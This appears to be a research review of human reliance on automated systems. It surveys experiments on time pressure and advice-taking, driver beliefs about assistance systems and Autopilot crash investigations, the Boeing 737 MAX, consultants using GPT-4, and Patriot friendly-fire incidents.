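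People can catch more of these errors when they have time and a reason to try. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, 450 online participants worked without a time limit. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and was told immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed right advice slightly more often (92% compared with 88%). Because the same group received both the pay and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

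### Two seconds to look at a face

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) studied a task closer to an operator's work. They showed 129 US adults 78 pairs of photographs online and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer. They then saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system and could change their answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs.

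| Viewing time | Right before advice | Right after advice | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The system helped most when people had the least time to look. They changed more answers in that condition, but as Hua and colleagues point out, their first answers were also less accurate and so differed from the system's more often. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that participants switched to the system's answer in about half of the disagreements at every speed. They would have done better to switch every time, because the system was right far more often than they were.

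Participants deferred to the system more often when they felt unsure, whether or not it was right. They changed about 30% of the answers they had marked as guesses when the system was right, and 33% when it was wrong. They changed 6.7% of the answers they had marked as definite in both cases. The system made its mistakes on the pairs that a real facial recognition program had found hardest to classify, and participants evidently saw nothing in those pairs to warn them.

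Hua and colleagues predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors when they had less time to look. On the pairs the system got wrong, people's accuracy fell after the advice by 44% of its starting level when they had two seconds to look, 45% with five and 31% with ten. This roughly fits the prediction, but the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers' first attempt used an easier set of faces. Its results followed the expected pattern, but none of the effects was statistically significant.

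Time pressure has corrected underreliance in some experiments. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which operators under time pressure tended to follow a highly reliable aid and did as well as the aid or better, whereas those with plenty of time tended to ignore it and did worse than the aid alone.

This helps only as long as the system is right, and people in a hurry do less of the searching that would catch its mistakes. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave participants five or ten seconds to search each simulated X-ray of a bag, with an aid that was 85% reliable on half of the trials. Participants had to uncover the image with a mouse, so the researchers could see how much of it they inspected. When there was no target, people with five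 seconds uncovered less of the image than people with ten. Hua and colleagues describe a similar result with medical X-rays, where people with an automated aid searched less of each image under greater time pressure.

Suppose a screener knows that her aid often misses ceramic knives. To use that knowledge, she has to keep looking after the aid has flagged nothing. A short time limit makes her more likely to stop early, so she may miss a knife even if she remembers the aid's weakness.

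### When in the decision the time runs short

Time pressure can make people rely on a system less. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants were more likely to follow the AI's suggestions when they had longer to make their final decision. The effect of giving them longer to study the case at the start depended on the task. Participants tended to keep their initial answers.

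A plausible explanation is that people need time to change their minds. Participants in the face-matching experiment had to look at the faces quickly but could take as long as they liked to reconsider, and they changed more answers when they had less time to look. If an operator has already formed a view and gets a recommendation seconds before she must act, she may keep that view. Time pressure could therefore lead to overreliance in one procedure and underreliance in another, depending on when the recommendation arrives.

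Making operators answer before they see a system's advice can reduce overreliance, but it adds a step, which complicates the case for using it under time pressure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared advice given before people answered a logic puzzle with advice given afterwards. Under time pressure, people were significantly faster when the advice came first.

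Giving the advice afterwards did not fully protect hurried people either. Their overreliance rose marginally, although the researchers thought this probably depended on how much time people had at each stage. They also found that people prone to overreliance used the same kind of advice differently from others, so a procedure that suits one crew member may not suit another.

### Simulated drone strikes

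Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to identify targets for a simulated drone. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, heard or read a robot's opinion, and answered again. They then decided whether to fire a missile.

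The robot described itself as fallible but did not mention that its advice was random. It disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, whether she was right or wrong.

| | 135 students | 423 online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |

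When the robot disagreed, participants also went against their initial identification in about two-thirds of their decisions about the missile. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their identification in 68% of disagreements with a humanoid robot and in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box.

Participants saw the symbols only briefly but could take as long as they liked to decide, so the results don't show how people make hurried decisions. The symbols were gone by the time the robot gave its opinion, and participants couldn't check their memory against them. They also never learned whether an answer had been right, so they had no record of the robot's performance.

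Participants therefore had only their impression of the robot to rely on. When the researchers asked online participants to rate performance on the task from 1 to 5, they gave the robot 3.8 on average and themselves 2.9. If a participant believed the robot was better, deferring to it was consistent with the acceptance rule, because she thought *p* was higher than *q*. But she misjudged *p*, having never seen the robot get an answer right.

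An attentive participant might have grown suspicious because the robot agreed with her in only six of 12 trials. If she is right 72% of the time, the robot is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they should agree in 68% of trials (0.72 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.10), or about eight of 12. But so few trials provide only weak evidence, and she would have to know her own accuracy to use it. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55% on average. When the robot agreed and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by 16 points, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

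People were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less easily swayed by bad advice to do harm than by bad advice to refrain from it. This difference would limit the damage if the worst error is killing civilians, but not if it is failing to stop an attack.

The experiment shows how much people will rely on a first impression when they have nothing better, but not that time pressure makes first impressions matter more. Shaw and Nave's timed experiment tests this more directly. Participants who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow the chatbot, but the time limit did not significantly change the strength of that relationship. The researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so the ratings may partly reflect how participants thought the session had gone.

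*Robots in the moral loop* is a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions. Participants with a robot adviser frequently questioned its moral understanding, and none wrote that they had followed it blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. Their written reasons can't show whether the robot's advice had influenced them. But people may well defer to a machine about what a photograph shows and still refuse to defer to it about whose life to save.

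### From volunteers to trained crews

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military threat-detection procedures, and they call for studies with military, police and emergency medical staff. The participants in their experiments, like those in the experiments of Shaw and Nave and of Hua and colleagues, were students or people recruited online or through a university laboratory, and a wrong answer cost them at most a small bonus.

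Some researchers deliberately study the general public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment in nine countries, asked people to identify aircraft before and after receiving a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers varied how much testing or training they said the adviser had received. They argued that surveying the public let them compare cultures without the bias that experts' training might introduce. But the effect of training is a large part of what anyone trying to predict crews' behavior needs to know.

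Research on face matching gives some idea of how time pressure affects accuracy. Hua and colleagues report that people who match faces for a living can perform no better than beginners, although highly trained facial examiners do reliably better. In one study they review, even these examiners were less accurate when they saw the faces for two seconds instead of 30, as were novices. The examiners worked without an automated aid, so the study does not show whether they would have relied on one more when rushed.

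A time limit is also hard to interpret unless we know how long the decision normally takes. According to Hua and colleagues, people usually need five or six seconds to compare two faces when unhurried, so a two-second limit constrains them but a ten-second limit hardly does. Thirty seconds is tight for a puzzle that requires algebra and a conversation with a chatbot, but would be generous for reading a label on a screen. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction* (2025), published through Belgium's Royal Military Academy, used limits of four and fifteen seconds for moral and other scenarios. Before applying any of these results to a crew, someone would have to measure how long its members take to make the same decision without time pressure.

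Training may help most with the cues. An experienced operator can often recognise at a glance what a beginner has to work out, so she may still spot a doubtful case when she has only two seconds. Some limits are also easier to check for in a hurry than others. She can see that a picture is dark, but she has to look for the date to find out that it is three days old. If the interface marked old pictures with a coloured border, she could spot them as quickly as dark ones.

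The experiments with the puzzles, the faces and the drone don't test this directly, because none of them taught participants a pattern in the system's errors. Shaw and Nave's chatbot and Holbrook and colleagues' robot erred at random, so there was no pattern to teach. A direct test would teach half the operators where a system fails, then give some people in each half plenty of time and others very little. If the training helped only the operators with plenty of time, operators would also need to practise using their knowledge of the system's limits at the speed of their actual work.

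## What users of deployed civilian systems believe about their limits

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence on whether people understand the systems they use comes from accident records and from surveys in which they describe their own beliefs and habits, rather than from tests of their understanding. Driver assistance has the most survey data and accident records.

### How makers define the limits of driver assistance

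SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, summarises them in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). A Level 1 system, such as adaptive cruise control, controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself but the driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver in certain conditions, such as in a city centre or below 25 miles per hour, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

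The maker states a system's operational design domain in terms of road type, speed, weather, time of day, traffic and similar conditions. A Level 4 car has to recognise when it is about to leave its domain, but with a Level 2 system the driver may have to do this. In a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, Tesla said it intended Autopilot's basic steering feature for controlled-access highways, which have no crossings (the report accompanies NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). If a driver uses the feature where it works less well, it "may" warn her, limit her speed or tell her to take over.

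### What drivers learn and forget about cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down to keep its distance from the car ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to brake. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied how people's idea of the system changes with use. They gave each of 51 drivers one of three descriptions of the same system. One was correct, one left out its problems, and one added problems that never occurred. Each driver then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

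The drivers' mental models converged on that of the correctly informed group, but their trust did not converge in the same way. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that trust grew steadily among drivers who had the correct description, even though they met the same failures as everyone else. Trust also grew, from a lower starting point, among drivers who had heard about imaginary problems. Among those who had heard of no problems, it fell from drive to drive and did not recover.

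The dissertation also describes a test of whether drivers acted on what they knew. They had a visual task to do while driving, and a driver who expected trouble would be likely to put it aside and watch the road. Correctly informed drivers did this when a difficult situation was developing. Drivers who hadn't heard of any problems did it only after they had experienced the problem once. Players in Bansal and colleagues' box-labelling game, by contrast, needed dozens of rounds to learn where their assistant failed. When a car doesn't slow down for the one in front, the driver can easily see that it has failed, and often why.

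Problems that drivers had heard about but never encountered also tended to drop out of their mental models, and by the second drive they had begun to pay less attention in the relevant situations. This did no harm in the simulator, because those problems did not exist. But a driver who has never encountered a problem cannot tell whether the warning was false or the problem just hasn't occurred yet.

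Drivers on real roads also tended to forget limits of adaptive cruise control (ACC) that they had read about but not encountered. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drive the same route ten times over two months. Drivers learned most on the first drive. Learning, trust and acceptance all levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and three and a half hours at the wheel.

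A driver's mental model can settle before it is complete. She will probably not meet a rare failure in her first ten drives, and by then her trust has levelled off and she has started to forget the warning in the manual. A good introduction would therefore not be enough by itself, and the dissertation recommends reminding drivers of the limits from time to time, for instance on the car's display.

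Drivers' knowledge of the limits of adaptive cruise control seems to matter when the system fails. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared people who used the system in their own cars with people who did not, 26 in all. The users' mental models affected how they reacted to a failure. The experiment found no effect of their trust in the system, but with so few drivers it could easily have missed one.

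### What regular users say

IIHS researchers surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, none of which is self-driving. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports how many said they were comfortable treating their system as self-driving. The other rows of the table come from IIHS's descriptions of the systems.

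| | Super Cruise (General Motors) | Autopilot (Tesla) | ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable treating it as self-driving | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Driver may take hands off the wheel | In some conditions | No | No |
| Lane centring when the driver steers | Pauses | Switches off | Stays on |

Users of all three systems said they were more likely to do other things, such as eating or texting, while the system was on. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), many users had needed to take over suddenly when the system did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. So not everyone had learned from such surprises to watch the road, although the simulator drivers had become more careful after one. Perhaps drivers learn from a surprise that ends well that they can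 take over in time.

The survey cannot show whether these people misunderstood their cars. Someone may know that her car can miss a stopped lorry and still feel comfortable looking away, because it hasn't happened to her. The survey also cannot separate the effect of a system from the effect of the people who buy it. Most Super Cruise owners were men over 50, while ProPILOT Assist owners were divided about equally between the sexes. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues warn that the results may not generalise.

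A product's name may also contribute to the differences. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey that asked 2,005 US drivers what they thought was safe to do with a driving system. They were told the system's name, but not who made it or what it could do. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of four other names, including "Super Cruise". 6% thought they could take a nap with "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the others.

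Yet regular users of Super Cruise were more likely than regular users of Autopilot to treat their car as self-driving, even though people unfamiliar with the systems expected less from the name "Super Cruise". A system's name may shape what a buyer expects at first, but other influences probably become stronger with regular use. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song.

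Users can also be wrong about basic facts they could check on any drive. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller showed 1,260 owners a video of a driver gently steering from one side of the lane to the other and asked how their own system would respond. Owners tended to say it would stay on and keep helping, including those whose system would stop helping.

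But the owners' answers about what they would do matched the system they really had. When shown a car approaching a lorry-sized load that sat on the lane line, owners whose systems stay on when they steer were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely if the load was weaving. Mueller thinks people whose system switches off whenever they steer may become reluctant to intervene because turning it back on is a nuisance. Players of Stall Catchers likewise could not say what kind of errors their assistant made, though the skilled ones rejected most of those errors. In both cases, people's descriptions of a system were a poor guide to how they would use it.

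Better displays and brief instruction fix only part of the problem. In the other study that IIHS reported in 2019, 80 volunteers sat behind the wheel of a Mercedes, watched videos and tried to tell from the dashboard what the assistance was doing. Most of those without training had trouble recognising when lane centring was inactive. Many of those who had learned the icons could tell when it was inactive, but often could not explain why. A driver who does not know the reason, such as the painted lines disappearing, cannot predict when it will happen again.

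### What crash investigators found

In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot that covered about two million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Its staff had examined 956 crashes and set aside about half, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

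- In 211 crashes, the front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145 crashes, the car lost grip and left the road, for example in the wet.
- In 111 crashes, the driver had switched off the steering by accident and the car left its lane.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard. The time was at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it was at least ten. In 82% of 135 crashes where the car had recorded the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Some crashes happened where the maker had never meant drivers to use the system. In Virginia, for example, a driver died when his car hit a lorry turning across a rural highway with cross traffic.

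Crash records are good evidence that drivers weren't paying attention, but weaker evidence about what they believed. A driver may have thought the car would stop for a lorry, or may have known it might not but got bored and stopped watching. The records also leave out everyone who understood the system's limits and took over in time. Nor do they give a reliable crash rate, because Tesla's cars mostly report crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record.

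The 111 accidental disengagements come closer to showing that drivers held a false belief. When a driver turned the wheel hard enough, the steering assistance stopped but the cruise control kept running, so the car held its speed and may have seemed to be working as before. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in most detail, 43 happened within five seconds. Tesla owners in the IIHS survey tended to believe that the system would keep steering in this situation, a mistake that the crash records show can be dangerous.

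NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers. It found that Autopilot was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, but had weak checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Drivers had crashed while satisfying those checks. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because, unlike words such as "assist" that other makers used, it didn't imply that the driver shared the work. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. Four months later, NHTSA closed the investigation but opened another into whether the recall had worked, after identifying 20 crashes in cars with the new software. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

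### Regulators and courts on names and expectations

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge wrote that the naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek (2026). Tesla's website had also described a system designed to make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It avoided a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in California by also dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing there (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*).

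In October 2026, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Tesla made the change to help win approval for the system there, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). American buyers still see the old name. A survey of new owners on both continents, before and after the change, could measure how the name affects real users, though differences between the two markets would complicate the comparison.

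The best-known court case concerns a 2019 crash in Florida. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, from the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), reports that a driver using Autopilot bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killed a 22-year-old woman and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

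Tesla has appealed the verdict. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the victims' side argued that the jury had heard enough evidence that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash.

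These decisions don't measure what drivers believe. A regulator can find a name misleading without showing that it misled any particular driver, and a jury can hold a company partly responsible for a defective product. But the decisions do mean that a maker can be liable for what it leads users to expect, even if the manual states the limits correctly. More decisions may follow. In March 2026, NHTSA moved its investigation of Full Self-Driving to the stage that typically precedes a recall and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

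### The Boeing 737 MAX

Tesla's drivers knew that Autopilot existed, but pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know about MCAS, a system that could push their aircraft's nose down. Boeing left it out of the pilots' flight manual. The company had added MCAS because the aircraft's new engines changed how it handled when its nose was high. If a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring it down. It relied on one sensor at a time and could act again after the pilots had corrected it.

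On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times, but the crew never worked out what was moving the tail, and all 189 people on board died. MCAS was not a learned system, and Boeing could have explained its rule to the pilots in a paragraph but had not done so.

The day before, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They did not know about MCAS either, but they switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, which is the standard response when the tail moves by itself, and landed safely. A third pilot was in the cockpit to help. In Norman's terms, their model was usable without being correct, since they knew how to stop the tail from moving whatever the cause.

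After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told pilots about the danger and reminded them of the procedure, which was to switch off the motor that moves the tail and then move the tail by hand. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew with the same kind of fault knew the procedure and switched off the motor, but the aircraft was already flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

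The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the tail. Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. Both crews that crashed faced several alarms at once, so they had to find the right response in a hurry, like participants in the experiments on time pressure. Two accidents are too few to show how much each factor contributed. But pilots cannot plan for the failure of a system they have never heard of, and Boeing could have described this one in a page of the manual.

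### What people think chatbots do

Chatbots have no agreed equivalent of an operational design domain, and people use them for almost anything. In a 2025 poll by the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, nearly half of American adults thought ChatGPT answers a question by looking up the exact answer in a database, and about a fifth thought it follows a prewritten script. The database belief is not completely wrong, because some chatbots search the web. But someone who holds it will expect either the right answer or none, and will not be on guard against an invented one.

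Public messages about AI influence what users believe about it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, showed US adults a roughly five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In an experiment with 470 people, those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, than those who saw another video or none. They got the same result nine months later in a second experiment with 604 people.

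In the second experiment, participants also looked up facts with a language model's help. Those who had seen the machine video, which explained how a model generates text, were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. This seems to conflict with the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, but the mistakes in that experiment were in spelling and grammar. Knowing that a model only produces likely text is at least a reason to take a contradiction seriously. Earlier research cited by Chen and colleagues found that people are less sensitive to whether an answer is correct than to whether it is consistent, so many of them would probably still accept a wrong answer that didn't contradict itself.

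### Consultants and the "jagged frontier"

The best-known evidence on professionals comes from a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic tasks. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as thinking of new products and writing about them, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work.

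The researchers designed another task to be beyond GPT-4. The consultants, who were well-paid experts in this kind of problem, had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The figures were misleading on their own, so the consultants had to notice details in the interviews to reach the right answer. About 84% of those who worked alone did so, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction.

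This result agrees with the laboratory studies in two ways. First, people expect a system that does well on one task to do well on others that look similar, as Vafa and colleagues found, and nothing about the spreadsheet task marked it as different. Second, general instruction in using a system can fail to protect people from its errors, or even make things worse. Unlike most participants in those studies, the consultants were professionals doing something close to their normal work, so it is harder to blame the result on a lack of skill or effort.

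The figures are out of date because they come from GPT-4, which dates from early 2023. Models have improved so much since then that a current one might well solve the spreadsheet task. Users now face different limits. A consultant who learned in 2023 never to trust a chatbot with interview notes may now be spending hours on work that it could do for her, and she has no manual that records when that changed.

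## What military crews understood about air defence and cockpit automation

Military crews learn about automated systems much as drivers and consultants do, from instruction, experience and reputation. They often have to use that knowledge in a hurry, but military work also differs from civilian work in five other ways:

- An enemy can change the inputs. Fog does not study a car's camera, but an enemy can find out what a system looks for and then avoid or imitate it.
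- Real engagements are rare, so most operators get little feedback on how a system performs in one.
- Armed forces keep performance data secret because an enemy could exploit a known weakness. The people who use the system may not see the data either.
- Crews change often. Operators who have learned a system's habits move to other posts.
- Many errors are irreversible. A driver may be able to brake late, but nobody can undo the destruction of a friendly aircraft.

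In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen draws on Jon Lindsay's argument that AI depends on large amounts of data and on stable collective judgements, both hard to find in war. He infers that drones tested in peacetime may not be robust enough for combat, and compares them to self-driving cars, which companies have mostly tested in sunny California and Arizona. The inference is plausible, but he supports it by analogy rather than with wartime performance data.

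The best-documented military accidents involve older air defence systems, which follow rules that engineers wrote. Many of these systems' limits could have been described exactly, so the accidents also show how well armed forces pass on what they already know.

### How Patriot fires

Patriot is a US Army air defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. It tracks objects in the sky and classifies them, for instance as aircraft or ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires at anything it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it.

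*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces how the Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. An engineer told him that the logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

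That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement. Outside scientists disputed how many missiles Patriot had stopped, but the Army regarded the system as a success. Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. He says the Army became complacent and trusted automatic mode more than was warranted.

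In the same war, a Patriot battery failed because of a limit its operators did not know about. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The computer of the battery defending the area had been running for about 100 hours, and its timing had drifted by about a third of a second. An incoming missile travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong place.

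According to *Machine Failing* (2024), technical specialists knew about the problem and had already written a correction, but they had a poor mental model of the operators. They doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it, so they did not treat the problem as urgent. Until the correction arrived, the operators needed only one clear instruction, to restart the computer every few hours.

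### The Tornado

At 2.48 in the morning on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives an unusually full account of what the Patriot crew could see.

The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Their screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

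The inquiry found several reasons for the misidentification. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

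Patriot had already factored in the lack of an IFF reply when it classified the aircraft. The crew may have taken the missing reply as independent confirmation of the symbol on the screen, and if so, they counted the same evidence twice.

The crew could also have waited. The inquiry concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An operator who knew that an early classification might change could have used part of her minute to see whether it did. The choice would still have been hard, because the crew might have died if they had waited and the object had been a missile. The Ministry of Defence found that their training had covered generic threats but not focused on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

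### One mistake in 20,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence department, considered Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

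Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. That was only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but US batteries engaged just 11 targets in total, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. This is the problem of rare targets again. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of its engagements. The Defense Science Board likewise judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

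A missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence of an enemy than it seemed. The board reported that the encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. If it failed on just one friendly sortie in 100, there would be 410 friendly flights without a reply and nine enemy missiles. Most of the 410 would not fly like missiles, but a crew would still need strong evidence from the flight path before treating an object that didn't reply as an enemy.

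### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before the system fired. Units left it in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its radar seeker near the missile's expected position, found a US Navy F/A-18 there instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

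The tactical director either did not know that "ready" would lead to an automatic launch or forgot it under pressure. He may have understood how well Patriot classified missiles but not foreseen how two settings would combine. Tesla drivers who accidentally switched off the steering assistance were surprised in a similar way.

The Defense Science Board, and Hawley in his earlier reports, held that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's 2017 account, Patriot had instead tracked something that was not there. The difference affects what training could have achieved. An operator who knew that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft as missiles would have had a reason to look for an aircraft on that path. If the track was false, she would have needed to know how interference appears on the screen.

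The Army's inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor in flight, which operators can do. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had acted as the Army trained them to. He doubted that the launch crew knew they had hit a friendly aircraft.

Pilots, like Patriot's users, had to guess what the system would do. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

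### What the Army knew and what it taught

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests before the war showed that Patriot misclassified some objects. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training and procedures did not cover it. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

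Hawley attributes the Patriot crews' ignorance mostly to developers who looked for technical fixes and to an air defence community that the Gulf War had made overconfident. In his account, the Army could have informed its crews but did not do so effectively. Secrecy therefore does not explain everything the crews did not know. It does limit what outsiders can check, because the Army's inquiry reports and the full Defense Science Board report are secret.

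The Army's inquiry criticised training for emphasising "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Crews practised set procedures and passed tests on them, so they and their commanders thought they were ready. Combat would have done little to correct that impression, because US forces made only 11 engagements in the war with up to 40 firing units, or about one for every four units.

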